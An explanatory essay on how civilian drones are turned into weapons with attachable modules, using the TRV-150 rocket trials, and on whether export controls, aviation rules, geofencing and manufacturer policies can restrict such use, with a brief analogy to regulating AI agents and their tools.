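# Bolt-On Weapons for Civilian Drones and the Limits of Controlling the Platform

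## How a civilian drone becomes a weapon

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, steered by a person on the ground, its own software, or both. Farmers spray crops with drones, surveyors map quarries with them, film crews hang cameras from them, and navies use them to move supplies between ships. In most of these jobs the drone carries an object to a chosen place, and that object could also be a weapon. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted foreign-made drones in December 2025, it quoted a national security determination that called drones "inherently dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

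Many goods are dual-use, including machine tools and fertiliser, but drones are an awkward case because they can be turned into weapons after they are sold and then turned back. A cargo drone becomes a weapon when someone attaches a launcher, a release device or a targeting computer, and it can go back to carrying cargo once the part is removed. The drone and the weapon may come from different companies, under different laws, and be put together for the first time on an airfield. Anyone who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to decide whether to control the aircraft, the attachment, the person, or none of them.

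### The layers of a drone

US rules, which the FCC repeats, define an uncrewed aircraft system as the aircraft together with its ground station, communication links and any other equipment that controls it from the ground. The system is easier to understand as five layers.

A drone's bottom layer is its frame, motors, propellers and battery, which determine how much it can lift and how far it can go. The next layer is the flight controller, a small computer that reads motion sensors and continuously adjusts the motors to keep the aircraft level and on course. On a drone with several rotors, it speeds up some motors and slows others. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of drone systems, notes that wind and changes in load disturb a drone's balance, and the controller has to correct for both.

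The communications layer is a radio link, such as Wi-Fi, a mobile network or a satellite connection, that carries commands to the drone and sends back video and status reports. The payload layer is whatever the drone carries beyond what it needs to fly, such as a camera, a parcel, a tank of pesticide or a rocket. Software is part of all the other layers. It estimates the drone's position, plans the route and draws the map on the operator's screen.

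Most of these layers can be replaced separately. The payload is the easiest to change, because working drones are designed to carry different ones. Batteries can be swapped in the field, and even the flight controller can be replaceable. Pixhawk, a family of open designs for drone electronics, has separate published standards for the autopilot, the payload connection and the battery. According to *Pixhawk Autopilot Bus (PAB) & Carriers*, a documentation page for the open-source autopilot software PX4, any flight controller that meets the standard will plug into any circuit board that meets it. Software can be changed with an update that isn't visible from the outside. Only the airframe is hard to swap, because a drone with a new airframe is more or less a new drone.

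The platform is the general-purpose vehicle that moves and carries things. A module is a part that someone can attach, remove or swap, and it gives the platform a new ability. The interface is the agreed mechanical, electrical and software connection between them. The open payload standard from Dronecode, a Linux Foundation project, specifies a mounting, a 40-pin connector and a shared message format, so that a camera or laser scanner from one company works on another company's drone.

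With a good interface, a platform's maker doesn't need to know much about the module attached to it. The British arms company BAE Systems makes a solar-powered high-altitude aircraft that can carry and power equipment for government customers, who may want to keep that equipment secret. "We don't need to know what the payload is," the company's Anthony Gregory told reporters, according to BAE Systems' *Media Brief Transcript* (2025). This appeals to customers with secrets, but makes it harder for regulators to rely on the manufacturer to monitor what its aircraft carry.

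### From water cans to rockets

The TRV-150 is an example of a cargo drone that became a weapon. It began as the T-150, an eight-rotor cargo drone from Malloy Aeronautics, a British firm that BAE Systems bought in January 2024. The number in the name is the drone's payload in pounds, equal to 68 kilograms. It can fly 45 kilometres empty and as little as 8 with a heavy load. A 2025 BAE Systems brochure for the series describes it as "payload agnostic" and lists both civilian and military users.

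The TRV-150 is the US Marine Corps version, supplied by Malloy's American partner, SURVICE Engineering. NAVAIR's *Tactical Resupply UAS ready for the fleet* (2023) reports that the Marines declared it ready for use in October 2023, after a unit in Hawaii received six aircraft and completed 36 training flights. It was meant to carry supplies to squads in places too dangerous for a crewed helicopter. In March 2025, Marines in the California mountains were using one to move cans of water.

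By then SURVICE and BAE Systems had been working for two months on arming it. They chose the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS), a BAE kit that turns an unguided 70 mm rocket into one that steers towards a spot of laser light. US forces have had the kit since 2012 and fire it from Apache helicopters and F-16 fighters. No military customer had asked for the kit on a cargo drone. "We self-funded this," SURVICE's Clark Dutterer told Herlick (2026). Herlick's Army news article, *Industry partners test drone-mounted rocket launcher at Fort Rucker*, dates the company spending from January 2025.

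The first firings took place at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in the spring of 2025. (The Army's accounts differ on whether this was April or May.) The drone fired three rockets, one at a time. *Dugway Proving Ground Showcases BAE Systems' APKWS Kit in Groundbreaking UAS Test* (Warner, 2025) reports that the first was inert, the second carried a live warhead to a parked van, and the third destroyed a small winged drone in flight. All three hit. The trial showed that a guided rocket could leave a hovering multirotor and reach its target, but not how often it would do so. Neil Appleton, Malloy's chief executive, later spoke of a "100% strike rate", which is accurate, but a system that missed half the time would still hit with all three rockets in one such trial out of eight, on average.

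A year later, on 20 May 2026, the companies flew the drone at Fort Rucker in Alabama with a launcher that holds three rockets side by side. Herlick reports that this test focused less on hitting targets than on the flight control software and how the aircraft reacted to the force of launch, especially when a rocket left one of the outer tubes. An off-centre push both shoves the aircraft and twists its nose to one side, a movement called yaw. The flight controller has to cancel both effects, neither of which occurs when the drone is simply carrying a crate of ammunition.

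The third trial was the closest to a combat task. In late September 2026, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the drone shot down several one-way attack drones (the kind that destroy themselves on hitting a target) during a single flight. *TRV-150 Drone Uses Three-Pod APKWS Launcher in Counter-UAS Test* (Satam, 2026) takes this from BAE's announcement, so it is the manufacturer's account of its own product. The trial was part of an exercise organised by the Pentagon's research and engineering office, so the government had at least some role by this stage.

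Arming the drone took more work than the term "bolt-on" suggests. Appleton told the 2025 briefing that the drone and the rocket were both at the top of the nine-step scale engineers use for technical maturity, but that joining them still took four months. Three companies did the work at Dugway, with three more in support, and another year passed before the three-shot launcher flew. The companies had to build a mounting, prove that the rocket would leave the aircraft safely, and develop software to keep the drone steady. The US Army now hopes that a standard weapon interface will reduce this work for later projects.

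Four months is still very quick for a weapons programme, and the weapon can be removed again. According to The Aviationist's *Malloy TRV-150 Electric VTOL Drone Demonstrates APKWS Capability* (2025), crews should be able to return the aircraft to supply work quickly, probably by swapping the load. Rockets also demand more of a platform than many other payloads would. The TRV-150 could already release its cargo automatically before anyone considered arming it.

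The TRV-150 is good evidence of what happens when a state and its suppliers decide to arm a logistics drone, but much weaker evidence about hobby drones bought from a shop. It was in military service before it carried a rocket. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Marines tap Service Engineering for man-portable uncrewed aircraft for battlefield resupply* reports one order of 31 aircraft for $9.8 million, or about $316,000 each if the price covered nothing else. The manufacturer of the rocket's guidance kit helped convert the drone, and the team had Army test ranges to work on. Armed groups have converted hobby drones with none of that help and by much cruder means.

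### Weapons, sensors and computers

The rocket launcher module was not enough on its own. APKWS needs laser light on the target, and The Aviationist pointed out after the Dugway firings that the TRV-150 had no laser of its own, so something else had to provide the beam. Weapons, sensors and computers each give a drone a different ability, so a rule that covers one may miss the others.

The weapon modules that do the damage are launchers and devices that release a load over a target. Few of them have a civilian use. A rocket launcher has no use in agriculture, for example, although a release device may be the same part that a delivery drone uses to lower parcels.

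Sensor modules find or mark the target, and almost all of them have innocent uses. A thermal camera that can find a lost walker can also find a soldier. A laser designator, which marks a target for a guided weapon, is more plainly military, but it can be somewhere other than on the aircraft that fires. An inspector who examined the armed drone would then see only part of the weapon system. This separation may not last. BAE already advertises onboard laser designation for its T-Series drones in its brochure, and newer versions of the rocket kit add an infrared seeker, so the laser doesn't have to stay on the target until impact.

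Added computers can also give a drone autonomy, so that it does for itself what a pilot would otherwise do. Hobbyists and companies often mount a second computer beside the flight controller for heavier work such as recognising objects, and Dronecode designed its modular flight controller partly so that manufacturers could add one. At the 2025 BAE briefing, John Simpson of the defence company QinetiQ described a military example, a flight over the Hebrides in which an operator at a copy of a Typhoon fighter's display sent tasks to a Banshee drone acting as a strike aircraft. The orders went over Link 16, NATO's standard data link, which can convey little more than "go here" or "bring back information", so software on the drone had to work out the rest.

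Autonomy is the hardest of the three to see. A launcher is visible under the aircraft, but new software may be added as a file, and often the software is already installed for civilian reasons. A soldier using the TRV-150 gives it a map reference, and the drone calculates whether it can get there, plans the route and makes the delivery. SURVICE developed these functions to save the operator work on supply runs, and they save the same work when the drone carries a rocket.

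### Five places to put the control

A platform-level control is a rule or safeguard that applies to the platform whatever someone later attaches to it. Examples include export limits on drones that fly beyond a certain distance and software that keeps drones away from airports. A licence to buy rocket launchers is not a platform-level control, because it applies to the module. Platform-level controls take effect before anyone has thought of a misuse, and they do not depend on guessing which module comes next. The TRV-150 illustrates their drawback. The aircraft that carried water in California and the one that fired rockets in Alabama had about the same range and payload capacity. A rule based on range and payload will treat the two alike, so it has to be either too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

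Proposals differ on whether to keep controlling the aircraft or to focus on something else. Some would continue to control its performance, as the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does. The MTCR is an informal group of states that coordinates export limits on missiles and drones, largely by range and payload. Others also focus on the aircraft, but want manufacturers to build in safeguards that restrict where it can fly and who can operate it. A third approach is to control the attachments instead, especially those that have no use except as part of a weapon. A fourth is to control the user through registration, criminal law and end-use controls, which require an export licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item is on no control list. Others think that modular weapons will remain in use, that armed forces should adopt them openly, and that protection has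 to come from detecting and stopping hostile drones.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If one part of an armed drone is hard to obtain, controls should naturally focus on that part. For the TRV-150 it was surely the guided rocket, which is not sold in shops, but a group that makes its own munitions may find the airframe or the radio harder to replace. People also disagree about whether anyone can inspect a combination that keeps changing. An inspector who certifies a drone may not know what it carries a few days later, and a second inspection may not help much if the dangerous addition is software.

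The remaining question also applies to AI agents. An agent is built around a general-purpose base model, which is the trained AI model before an operator connects it to anything. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, gives the model memory, a working loop and tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a network scanner. If most of an agent's dangerous ability comes from those tools, people who write rules for AI can learn from the long debate over drones. If most of it is already in the model, the comparison could mislead them, because they would then need to control the platform itself, which is the model.

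## Controlling the aircraft by range, payload and endurance

Performance limits are attractive because officials can apply them before a sale. They can weigh a drone, check how much fuel it holds and calculate how far it will fly, and the results don't depend on who is buying. End-use controls are less reliable because the buyer may lie about what the aircraft is for or resell it later.

Large long-range drones also come from few suppliers, so a small group of governments has some hope of restricting them. The Stimson Center's *UAV Export Controls and Regulatory Challenges* (2015), the report of a think-tank working group, counts fifteen countries that had exported drones of any kind, but only two American firms that were exporting the largest class. Ten years later the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists three reported exporters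 of that class: the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. (An Emirati official told the researchers that the country exported none.)

Tom Karako wants to reform or abandon the MTCR, but in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he credits it with slowing or reversing missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Those programmes were for large rockets, however, and the MTCR's thresholds date from the same period.

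### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

The MTCR grew out of a US policy, set by President Reagan in 1982, to hinder the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In April 1987, seven governments announced the regime's common export guidelines. It now has 35 members.

Its founders needed a definition of a nuclear-capable missile. A Pentagon working group arrived at one in June 1983, according to an account reprinted in Karako's paper by Richard Speier, who wrote a history of the negotiations. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg, and the group chose 500 kg. It based the range on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to appear. A planner there would want to keep launchers well behind the border and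 hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

The two numbers are therefore based on a crude bomb of the 1980s and the geography of one peninsula, but they still divide the regime's list into two categories.

Category I contains complete rockets and drones that can deliver at least 500 kg to a distance of at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. Members have agreed to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever their purpose, and never to export the factories that make them. Category II contains everything else on the list, and members decide on those exports case by case. Since 1993 it has included complete drones that can fly 300 km with any payload, because a weight threshold made little sense for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than nuclear ones.

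The regime's guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export rules, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no member can veto another's exports. Members promise not to undercut each other, so if one refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before making the same sale.

### Trading payload for range

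An aircraft doesn't have a single range or a single payload. A drone that burns fuel can lift a certain useful load, and its operator divides that load between fuel and everything else. Suppose a drone has a useful load of 600 kg and burns 0.3 kg of fuel per kilometre. With weights in kilograms, its range in kilometres is:

range = (600 − payload) ÷ 0.3

The drone belongs in MTCR Category I because it can deliver 500 kg over a distance of 300 km. With 500 kg loaded, it has 100 kg left for fuel, enough to fly about 330 km. The manufacturer sells it to carry 200 kg of survey equipment, which leaves 400 kg for fuel, enough for about 1,330 km. That advertised payload is less than half the MTCR's 500 kg and would put the drone in Category II, but an owner can load 500 kg without altering the aircraft.

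The drone exceeds the threshold only narrowly. At exactly 300 km it needs 90 kg of fuel and can carry 510 kg, so a manufacturer could bring it back under the threshold by cutting the useful load by slightly more than 10 kg. The calculation also assumes constant fuel use, but a drone with 500 kg of cargo stays heavy and probably burns more per kilometre than one that takes off carrying mostly fuel and gets lighter as it flies. If fuel use rose by more than about 11%, the range with 500 kg would fall below 300 km. The airframe also needs the space and strength to carry the larger load. Officials need engineering data to classify the drone correctly, because the manufacturer's advertised figures are not enough.

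The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires governments to take account of the ability to trade range against payload when they review an export. Range means the furthest the aircraft could fly one way, with full tanks and no wind, at its most efficient speed and height. Limits on its radio link or on how the operator is allowed to fly it don't count, so a manufacturer can't get a long-range drone into a lower category by selling it with a short-range radio. Payload means all the mass the aircraft can carry that isn't used to keep it in the air, including cameras, munitions and the removable structures that hold them. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of an older handbook to the Annex, warns that a drone's inherent range and payload capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specification and can be harder to work out than a ballistic missile's.

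Manufacturers do design aircraft to stay below the threshold. According to the Stimson Center's report, General Atomics modified its Predator drone in 2010 so that customers could not fit weapons to it. The new model, the Predator XP, fell into Category II and won an export licence. This supports performance limits, since the rule led a company to sell a less dangerous aircraft, but the change that made the difference was to what the aircraft could carry.

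The T-150 cargo drone is far below both thresholds. Its 68 kg payload is less than a seventh of 500 kg. Trading payload for range wouldn't get it to 300 km, because even with no cargo it can fly only 45 km, less than a sixth of that distance. Arming the drone doesn't change this, because the MTCR counts rockets as payload.

The MTCR does control drones on the basis of one attachment, a spraying system. Category II includes any drone that can navigate by itself or fly beyond its operator's sight, if it has, or is designed to take, a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres. Range is irrelevant, presumably because even a short-range sprayer could spread a chemical or biological agent. Oddly, a cargo drone with the T-150's performance would be on the MTCR list with a 25-litre pesticide tank but not with three guided rockets, although other export lists cover the rockets and the launcher.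 The drafters could write the spraying rule because they had a particular danger in mind, and they added it to the performance limits because those limits could not have covered that danger.

### Whether a drone is a missile

The longest-running complaint about the MTCR concerns aircraft much bigger than the T-150. When the regime's founders chose the threshold, the only unmanned aircraft that could reach it were cruise missiles, according to the Stimson Center's report. Manufacturers then built surveillance and strike drones that exceeded it, including the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The manufacturers' governments had to treat these drones like missiles, with a strong presumption against export.

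Egeli (2016) called this a paradox. Drones of the Predator and Reaper type are worse at delivering nuclear weapons than missiles or crewed combat aircraft, yet the regime doesn't cover crewed aircraft at all. Egeli added that a company building a crewed aircraft could easily buy a laser designator for it, while a company building a drone could not, even if the drone was unarmed and below the MTCR thresholds. In Egeli's view, the United States and its allies were using a rule about weapons of mass destruction to protect their lead in ordinary military technology.

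American officials came to make much the same complaint, for commercial reasons. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the regime shut its members out of a growing market for slow drones and left it to less scrupulous sellers. The drones spread anyway, with weaker conditions attached. Ford also argued that a standard based on fixed technical numbers gets worse as the technology improves, a criticism that applies to every rule in this section.

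In March 2018 the United States proposed that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime treat drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, even if they could carry 500 kg over 300 km. Cruise missiles would have stayed in Category I. The regime works by consensus, and after two years of meetings some members still objected, so in July 2020 the US government adopted the 800 km/h limit as its own reading of the existing guidelines. It argued that a good enough case can overcome the presumption of denial for Category I exports, and that slow drones now counted as such a case.

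The Biden administration kept this policy, and in January 2025 it gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to certain partners. On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Officials now judge each sale on its merits under the general US policy on arms transfers, and the risk of proliferation is still a factor. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025) reports that the change made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

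The MTCR's list still includes the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds, and the United States is still a member. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes the State Department calling the regime "an important component of U.S. national security policy". However, the United States now reviews exports of American drones that cross these thresholds, which it would probably have refused before.

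Defenders of the old policy replied that it cost American industry little. The Stimson Center's report noted that most foreign manufacturers worked under governments that followed the MTCR or claimed to, and that the expected civilian uses, such as crop spraying and small deliveries, involved payloads far below the threshold. This argument was reasonable in 2015 but is weaker today. In a discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), Kari Bingen named China, Turkey and Iran as the leading exporters of armed drones.

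The other reply was about precedent, and it has held up better. The Stimson Center's report said members had needed a year and a half of difficult negotiation to bring space rockets under Category I, and some people already wanted looser rules for these and for large missile-defence interceptors. An exemption for drones would lead to requests for other exemptions. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that the same reasoning could later justify looser controls on conventionally armed missiles, because armed forces increasingly use them in ordinary operations too. Close allies seem to have worried as well. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center on "great and widespread opposition" among them to the 2020 decision.

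Van Diepen's expectations have partly come true. The 800 km/h limit lasted about five years before the State Department adopted a policy that, according to Karako at the CSIS discussion, treats "all" drones as aircraft. Within nine days of that announcement, Karako published the paper calling for a presumption of approval when close allies want to buy or build long-range missiles. The proposal is not yet policy, but Van Diepen expected someone to make that argument.

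The critics are surely right that a slow drone with long wings is a poor way to deliver a nuclear bomb, and that a rule that treats it like a Scud uses the wrong criteria. But a government might still sensibly restrict sales of a drone like the Reaper, which is dangerous because of its sensors, its guided weapons and the hours it can spend over a target. The MTCR was never designed to take these into account.

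### From thirty minutes to three hours

Most civilian drones fall well short of the MTCR's thresholds, so the export-control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement matter more for them. The Arrangement is an informal group of states that keeps common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. The United States implements the Wassenaar entry on drones as item 9A012, which covers non-military drones designed to fly beyond the operator's unaided sight. It sorts them mainly by endurance, the time they can stay in the air, calculated at sea level with no wind.

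Until January 2026, 9A012 covered any such drone that could fly for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if it could also take off and stay under control in gusts of 25 knots (about 46 km/h). The gust test was presumably meant to separate serious machines from toys. Exporters needed a licence to send any of these drones to a country other than Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom, unless a standing exception applied.

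The Commerce Department revised the item twice in 2026. In January, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), which removed the licence requirement for drones with less than an hour's endurance when they go to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The rule also let exporters send certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners without an individual licence, if the aircraft cannot deliver 500 kg over 300 km.

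The second rule took effect on 13 August and went much further. According to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), it abolished the gust test and raised the threshold for national security controls to three hours. The table shows the effect on ordinary commercial drones, leaving aside licence exceptions.

| Endurance | Before 2026 | From January 2026 | From August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
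| 30 minutes to under 1 hour, steady in 25-knot gusts | Licence for all but three countries | No licence for most Wassenaar members | No licence for most countries |
| 1 hour to under 3 hours | Licence for all but three countries | No change | No licence for most countries |
| 3 hours or more | Licence for all but three countries | No change | No change |

Drones that fly for less than three hours still face some limits. The law firm Steptoe notes that missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of 300 km or more, regardless of payload. Drones with certain sensitive sensors also stay under the stricter rules, and exporters still need licences for military buyers in some countries. A drone that flies for just under three hours can escape the missile controls only if it cruises at about 100 km/h or slower, because a faster one could cover 300 km in that time.

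The department's reason for the change was foreign availability, the argument that a control achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent product from someone else. According to *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026), the old controls had become ineffective because drones at the old thresholds were readily available around the world. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) reports that most commercial drones can now fly for more than 30 minutes, and that the department found universities and open-source communities openly teach the knowledge behind drones that fly for an hour or more.

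This seems right for drones near the old thresholds. It is less obvious at the new one, because "an hour or more" covers a wide range, and the case must be stronger for a drone that flies for 70 minutes than for one that flies for 170. The department also had a reason to reach this conclusion, because the president had already directed it to make exports easier in a June 2025 order titled "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". On the day the August rule took effect, the president also announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and parts, citing American dependence on foreign suppliers. The two measures are consistent, since both respond to the strength of foreign manufacturers, but they make it hard to treat the rule as purely a judgement about security.

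The January rule may also have lifted only a small burden. The department expected it to reduce licence applications by just 30 a year. Either American firms were selling few of these drones to the countries concerned, or most buyers had already gone elsewhere because of the licence requirement.

Foreign availability affects whether a control works, but it doesn't change how dangerous the drone is. A drone with an hour's endurance is equally useful to an armed group whether one company sells it or fifty do. If the main exporting countries all restricted a product, foreign availability would fall and the case for lifting the control would weaken. This is why MTCR members promise not to undercut one another, but the promise helps little when the leading sellers are outside the group or the product is cheap and easy to make.

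Performance limits remain reasonable for large aircraft. A drone that can fly 300 km still needs a missile-technology licence or a specific exception to leave the United States. Few companies make the largest models, so restricting those models may still have some effect.

Range and payload limits are much weaker for small drones. The Stimson Center's report warned in 2015 that a coordinated swarm of small drones could be highly lethal and still fall outside Category I of the MTCR. Endurance limits can cover smaller aircraft than the MTCR does, but only if the threshold is low. An American civilian drone with the T-150's performance would have to average more than 90 km/h to cover its 45 km range in under half an hour. It probably flies for longer than that, so the old rule, with its half-hour threshold, would have covered it if it was steady in gusts. The new threshold is three hours, and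 the drone would have to average only 15 km/h to take that long over the same distance, so the new rule almost certainly doesn't restrict it on endurance.

The Commerce Department could control that drone by returning the threshold to 30 minutes. It would then require licenses for most commercial drones on the market, whatever their buyers planned to carry.

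## Building safeguards into the aircraft

Another way to control the aircraft is to let people buy it freely but have the manufacturer make it harder to misuse. The drone might stop at the edge of an airport's airspace, for example, or broadcast its operator's registration number while it flies.

Building safeguards into the aircraft is attractive because a few companies make most drones. DJI, a Chinese company, sells more than half of the world's civilian drones by most estimates, so one change to its software can reach more people than an export office could check. The safeguard also stays in the drone when its owner resells it.

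Most existing safeguards limit where a drone flies or identify its pilot, and very few concern what it carries.

### What civil aviation rules check

Civil aviation authorities mostly try to prevent accidents. The EU's design rules for small drones are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which now has seven classes, from C0 to C6. A manufacturer selling a drone in one of these classes must show that the drone meets that class's requirements and put the class label on it. C0 is for drones under 250 g, while C3 goes up to 25 kg, including the payload.

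*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* (2020) rewrote the requirements for each class of drone. A C3 drone must run on electricity, behave predictably if it loses its radio link, and warn the pilot when its battery is low. The manufacturer must state the mass, dimensions and interfaces of the payloads it allows, along with any other restrictions. The manufacturer could therefore rule out weapons in the manual, but nothing obliges it to. The legal definition of payload covers both cameras and rocket launchers.

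Manufacturers assess a drone against the requirements of its class, which don't mention weapons. They must consider "all intended and foreseeable operating conditions", and after several years of war in Ukraine these arguably include armed use, but that doesn't add a requirement about weapons. A single EU country would also struggle to add one, because member states may not restrict the sale of a compliant drone over matters the regulation already covers.

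American rules are changing, mainly for flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators need an individual waiver for these flights under Part 107, the rules the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 2016. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 to make such flights routine. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining traditional type certification. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their payload, and a loaded cargo drone like the T-150 would probably weigh well under that limit.

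The law gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since July. Until the rule takes effect, the FAA will continue to approve package deliveries under Part 135, its rules for air carriers. The FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) lists security and record keeping among the proposal's subjects, so the proposal isn't only about accidents. Still, the main check on the aircraft's design would be a declaration by the company that sells it.

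### Bans on weapons and dropped loads

The US ban on armed civilian drones applies to flying them. Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 makes it illegal to operate a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA has authorised it. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) defines a dangerous weapon as anything that someone uses to cause death or serious injury, or that could readily do so. This covers improvised weapons as well as guns. The notice also warns against fireworks and flamethrowers, which people had been attaching to drones and filming. The maximum civil penalty at the time was $25,000 for each violation.

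Section 363 binds the operator, so a company can still sell a drone strong enough to carry a gun, or a bracket to hold one, unless another weapons law prevents it. The FAA has considered going further. In *Safe and Secure Operations of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a notice prompted by safety and national security concerns, it asked the public whether small drones needed more payload restrictions and new design requirements.

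EU law reaches a similar result by restricting cargo. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) created an "open" category of flights that need no advance permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight. It may not drop any material or carry dangerous goods, which include explosives, poisons and flammable liquids. The ban on dropping material presumably covers crop spraying as well as weapons.

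An operator who wants to do any of these things generally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. Carrying dangerous goods that could seriously harm bystanders in an accident requires a certified drone and a certified operator. (In the United States, the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) or Drone Operations* requires drones carrying dangerous goods to meet the same rules as crewed aircraft.) The risk assessment covers how many people live below the route, what other aircraft use the airspace and how well trained the crew is. It also covers the purpose of the flight, but the operator supplies that information, and a person planning an attack will not apply for authorisation.

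These are civil rules. Armed forces have their own, including legal reviews of new weapons.

### Certifying a module with its host

One part of the EU rules deals directly with attachments. Class C5 is for drones that fly in a "standard scenario", a type of flight for which the authorities have already worked out the precautions. The operator only has to declare that it will follow them, which is much easier than applying for an authorisation. A C5 drone must meet most of the C3 requirements and several extra ones, including a low-speed mode and a system that lets the pilot end the flight in an emergency. This system must be independent of the automatic flight controls, force the drone down and soften the impact.

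An operator doesn't have to buy a new drone to get these features. Another company can sell an accessory kit that turns a C3 drone into a C5 drone, even if it had nothing to do with making the original aircraft. The European Commission attached several conditions:

- The kit's manufacturer must list every C3 drone that the kit fits, and each of those drones must already have the necessary interfaces.
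- The kit may not change the drone's software or stop it from meeting the C3 requirements.
- Every accessory must carry the C5 label, and the kit must have a serial number.
- The manufacturer must sign a declaration that identifies the type of drone and the class it will belong to after conversion.

A module and its host can therefore be legally approved together, even though different companies made them and the owner assembles them at home. The kit's manufacturer takes responsibility for the combination, and nobody has to test the kit on drones that aren't on the list, which saves a lot of work. The same regulation requires manufacturers who sell a drone with optional accessories to measure its noise in every possible configuration. Five accessories that can each be fitted independently give 2⁵ = 32 configurations, and ten give 1,024.

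The ban on software changes is particularly useful because such changes are hard to see. It would also exclude many of the modules that turn drones into weapons. The TRV-150's rocket launcher, for example, needed new flight software, so it couldn't have qualified as this sort of kit even if it had been a civilian product.

The checks are not especially strict. A manufacturer can assess its own kit if it follows the published European standards where they exist. iTeh's *Luft- und Raumfahrt* describes a draft standard for the kits that covers compatibility and independence from the drone's software, but only for battery-powered drones with rotors.

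Regulators could probably use the same method for winches and release devices, listing the drones each part may be fitted to and requiring a serial number on each part. It would work best for customers who benefit from the label. Operators buy C5 kits to fly without applying for an authorisation, but an armed group has no such reason to buy an approved release device.

### Remote identification and geofencing

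Remote identification is roughly a number plate broadcast by radio. Under the EU rules, a C3 drone has to transmit its operator's registration number, its own serial number, position, height, course and speed, the pilot's position and any emergency. Ordinary mobile phones must be able to receive the signal. The manufacturer has to build in a tamper-resistant system, and the operator has to enter the registration number. The United States has a similar requirement, which the FAA has enforced since March 2024.

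None of this information describes the payload. A police officer near a stadium could use the broadcast to find out which drone is overhead and where its pilot is standing, which is very useful, but the broadcast would be the same whether the drone carried a camera or a bomb. Owners can also bolt on remote identification, just as they can bolt on a weapon, and the EU has a separate set of requirements for these add-on transmitters.

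Geofencing is software that keeps a drone out of certain areas. For C3 drones, the EU requires "geo-awareness" rather than geofencing. Geo-awareness warns the pilot when the drone is about to break an airspace restriction but leaves the decision to the pilot. Manufacturers may add geofencing, as long as it doesn't make the flight less safe and the pilot can tell what is happening. C6 drones must be able to stay inside a set volume of air, but the operator programs the boundaries.

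For years DJI's software blocked flights near major airports and other sensitive sites unless the user obtained an exemption from the company. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, having already made a similar change in much of Europe. It pointed out that the FAA had never required geofencing and argued that the operator should decide whether to fly.

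This argument has some merit, since a police force or a firefighting team with permission to fly near an airport shouldn't have to ask a private company as well. But the decision shows how fragile a voluntary safeguard is. DJI's geofencing applied only to its own products, and the company could remove it with a software update without a regulator's approval. Market concentration had made the safeguard very effective, but it also allowed a single company to remove most of it.

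Geofencing works better for airports, which stay in one place, than for a crowd or a visiting president. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, note that manufacturers typically load restrictions onto a drone in advance, while authorities announce temporary ones for large events. They found few ways to enforce the temporary restrictions when a drone's user intends to ignore them.

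### Promises from manufacturers

The war in Ukraine tested how far a dominant manufacturer could control the use of its drones. Both armies were using DJI drones within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and in March the Ukrainian government asked the company to block Russian users. DJI offered to geofence Ukraine if the government made a formal request. However, the software could restrict drones only by location, not by which side was flying them, and DJI warned that the restriction would affect every DJI drone in the country, including Ukraine's own.

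In April 2022 DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine and said that it didn't want anyone to use its drones in combat. The suspension bound only DJI and the dealers it supplied there, so volunteers could still buy drones from shops in other countries and drive them to the front. Both armies went on flying DJI drones in large numbers. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a manufacturer's refusal to sell, because DJI had more control over the supply of small drones than any other company and still couldn't keep them out of the war.

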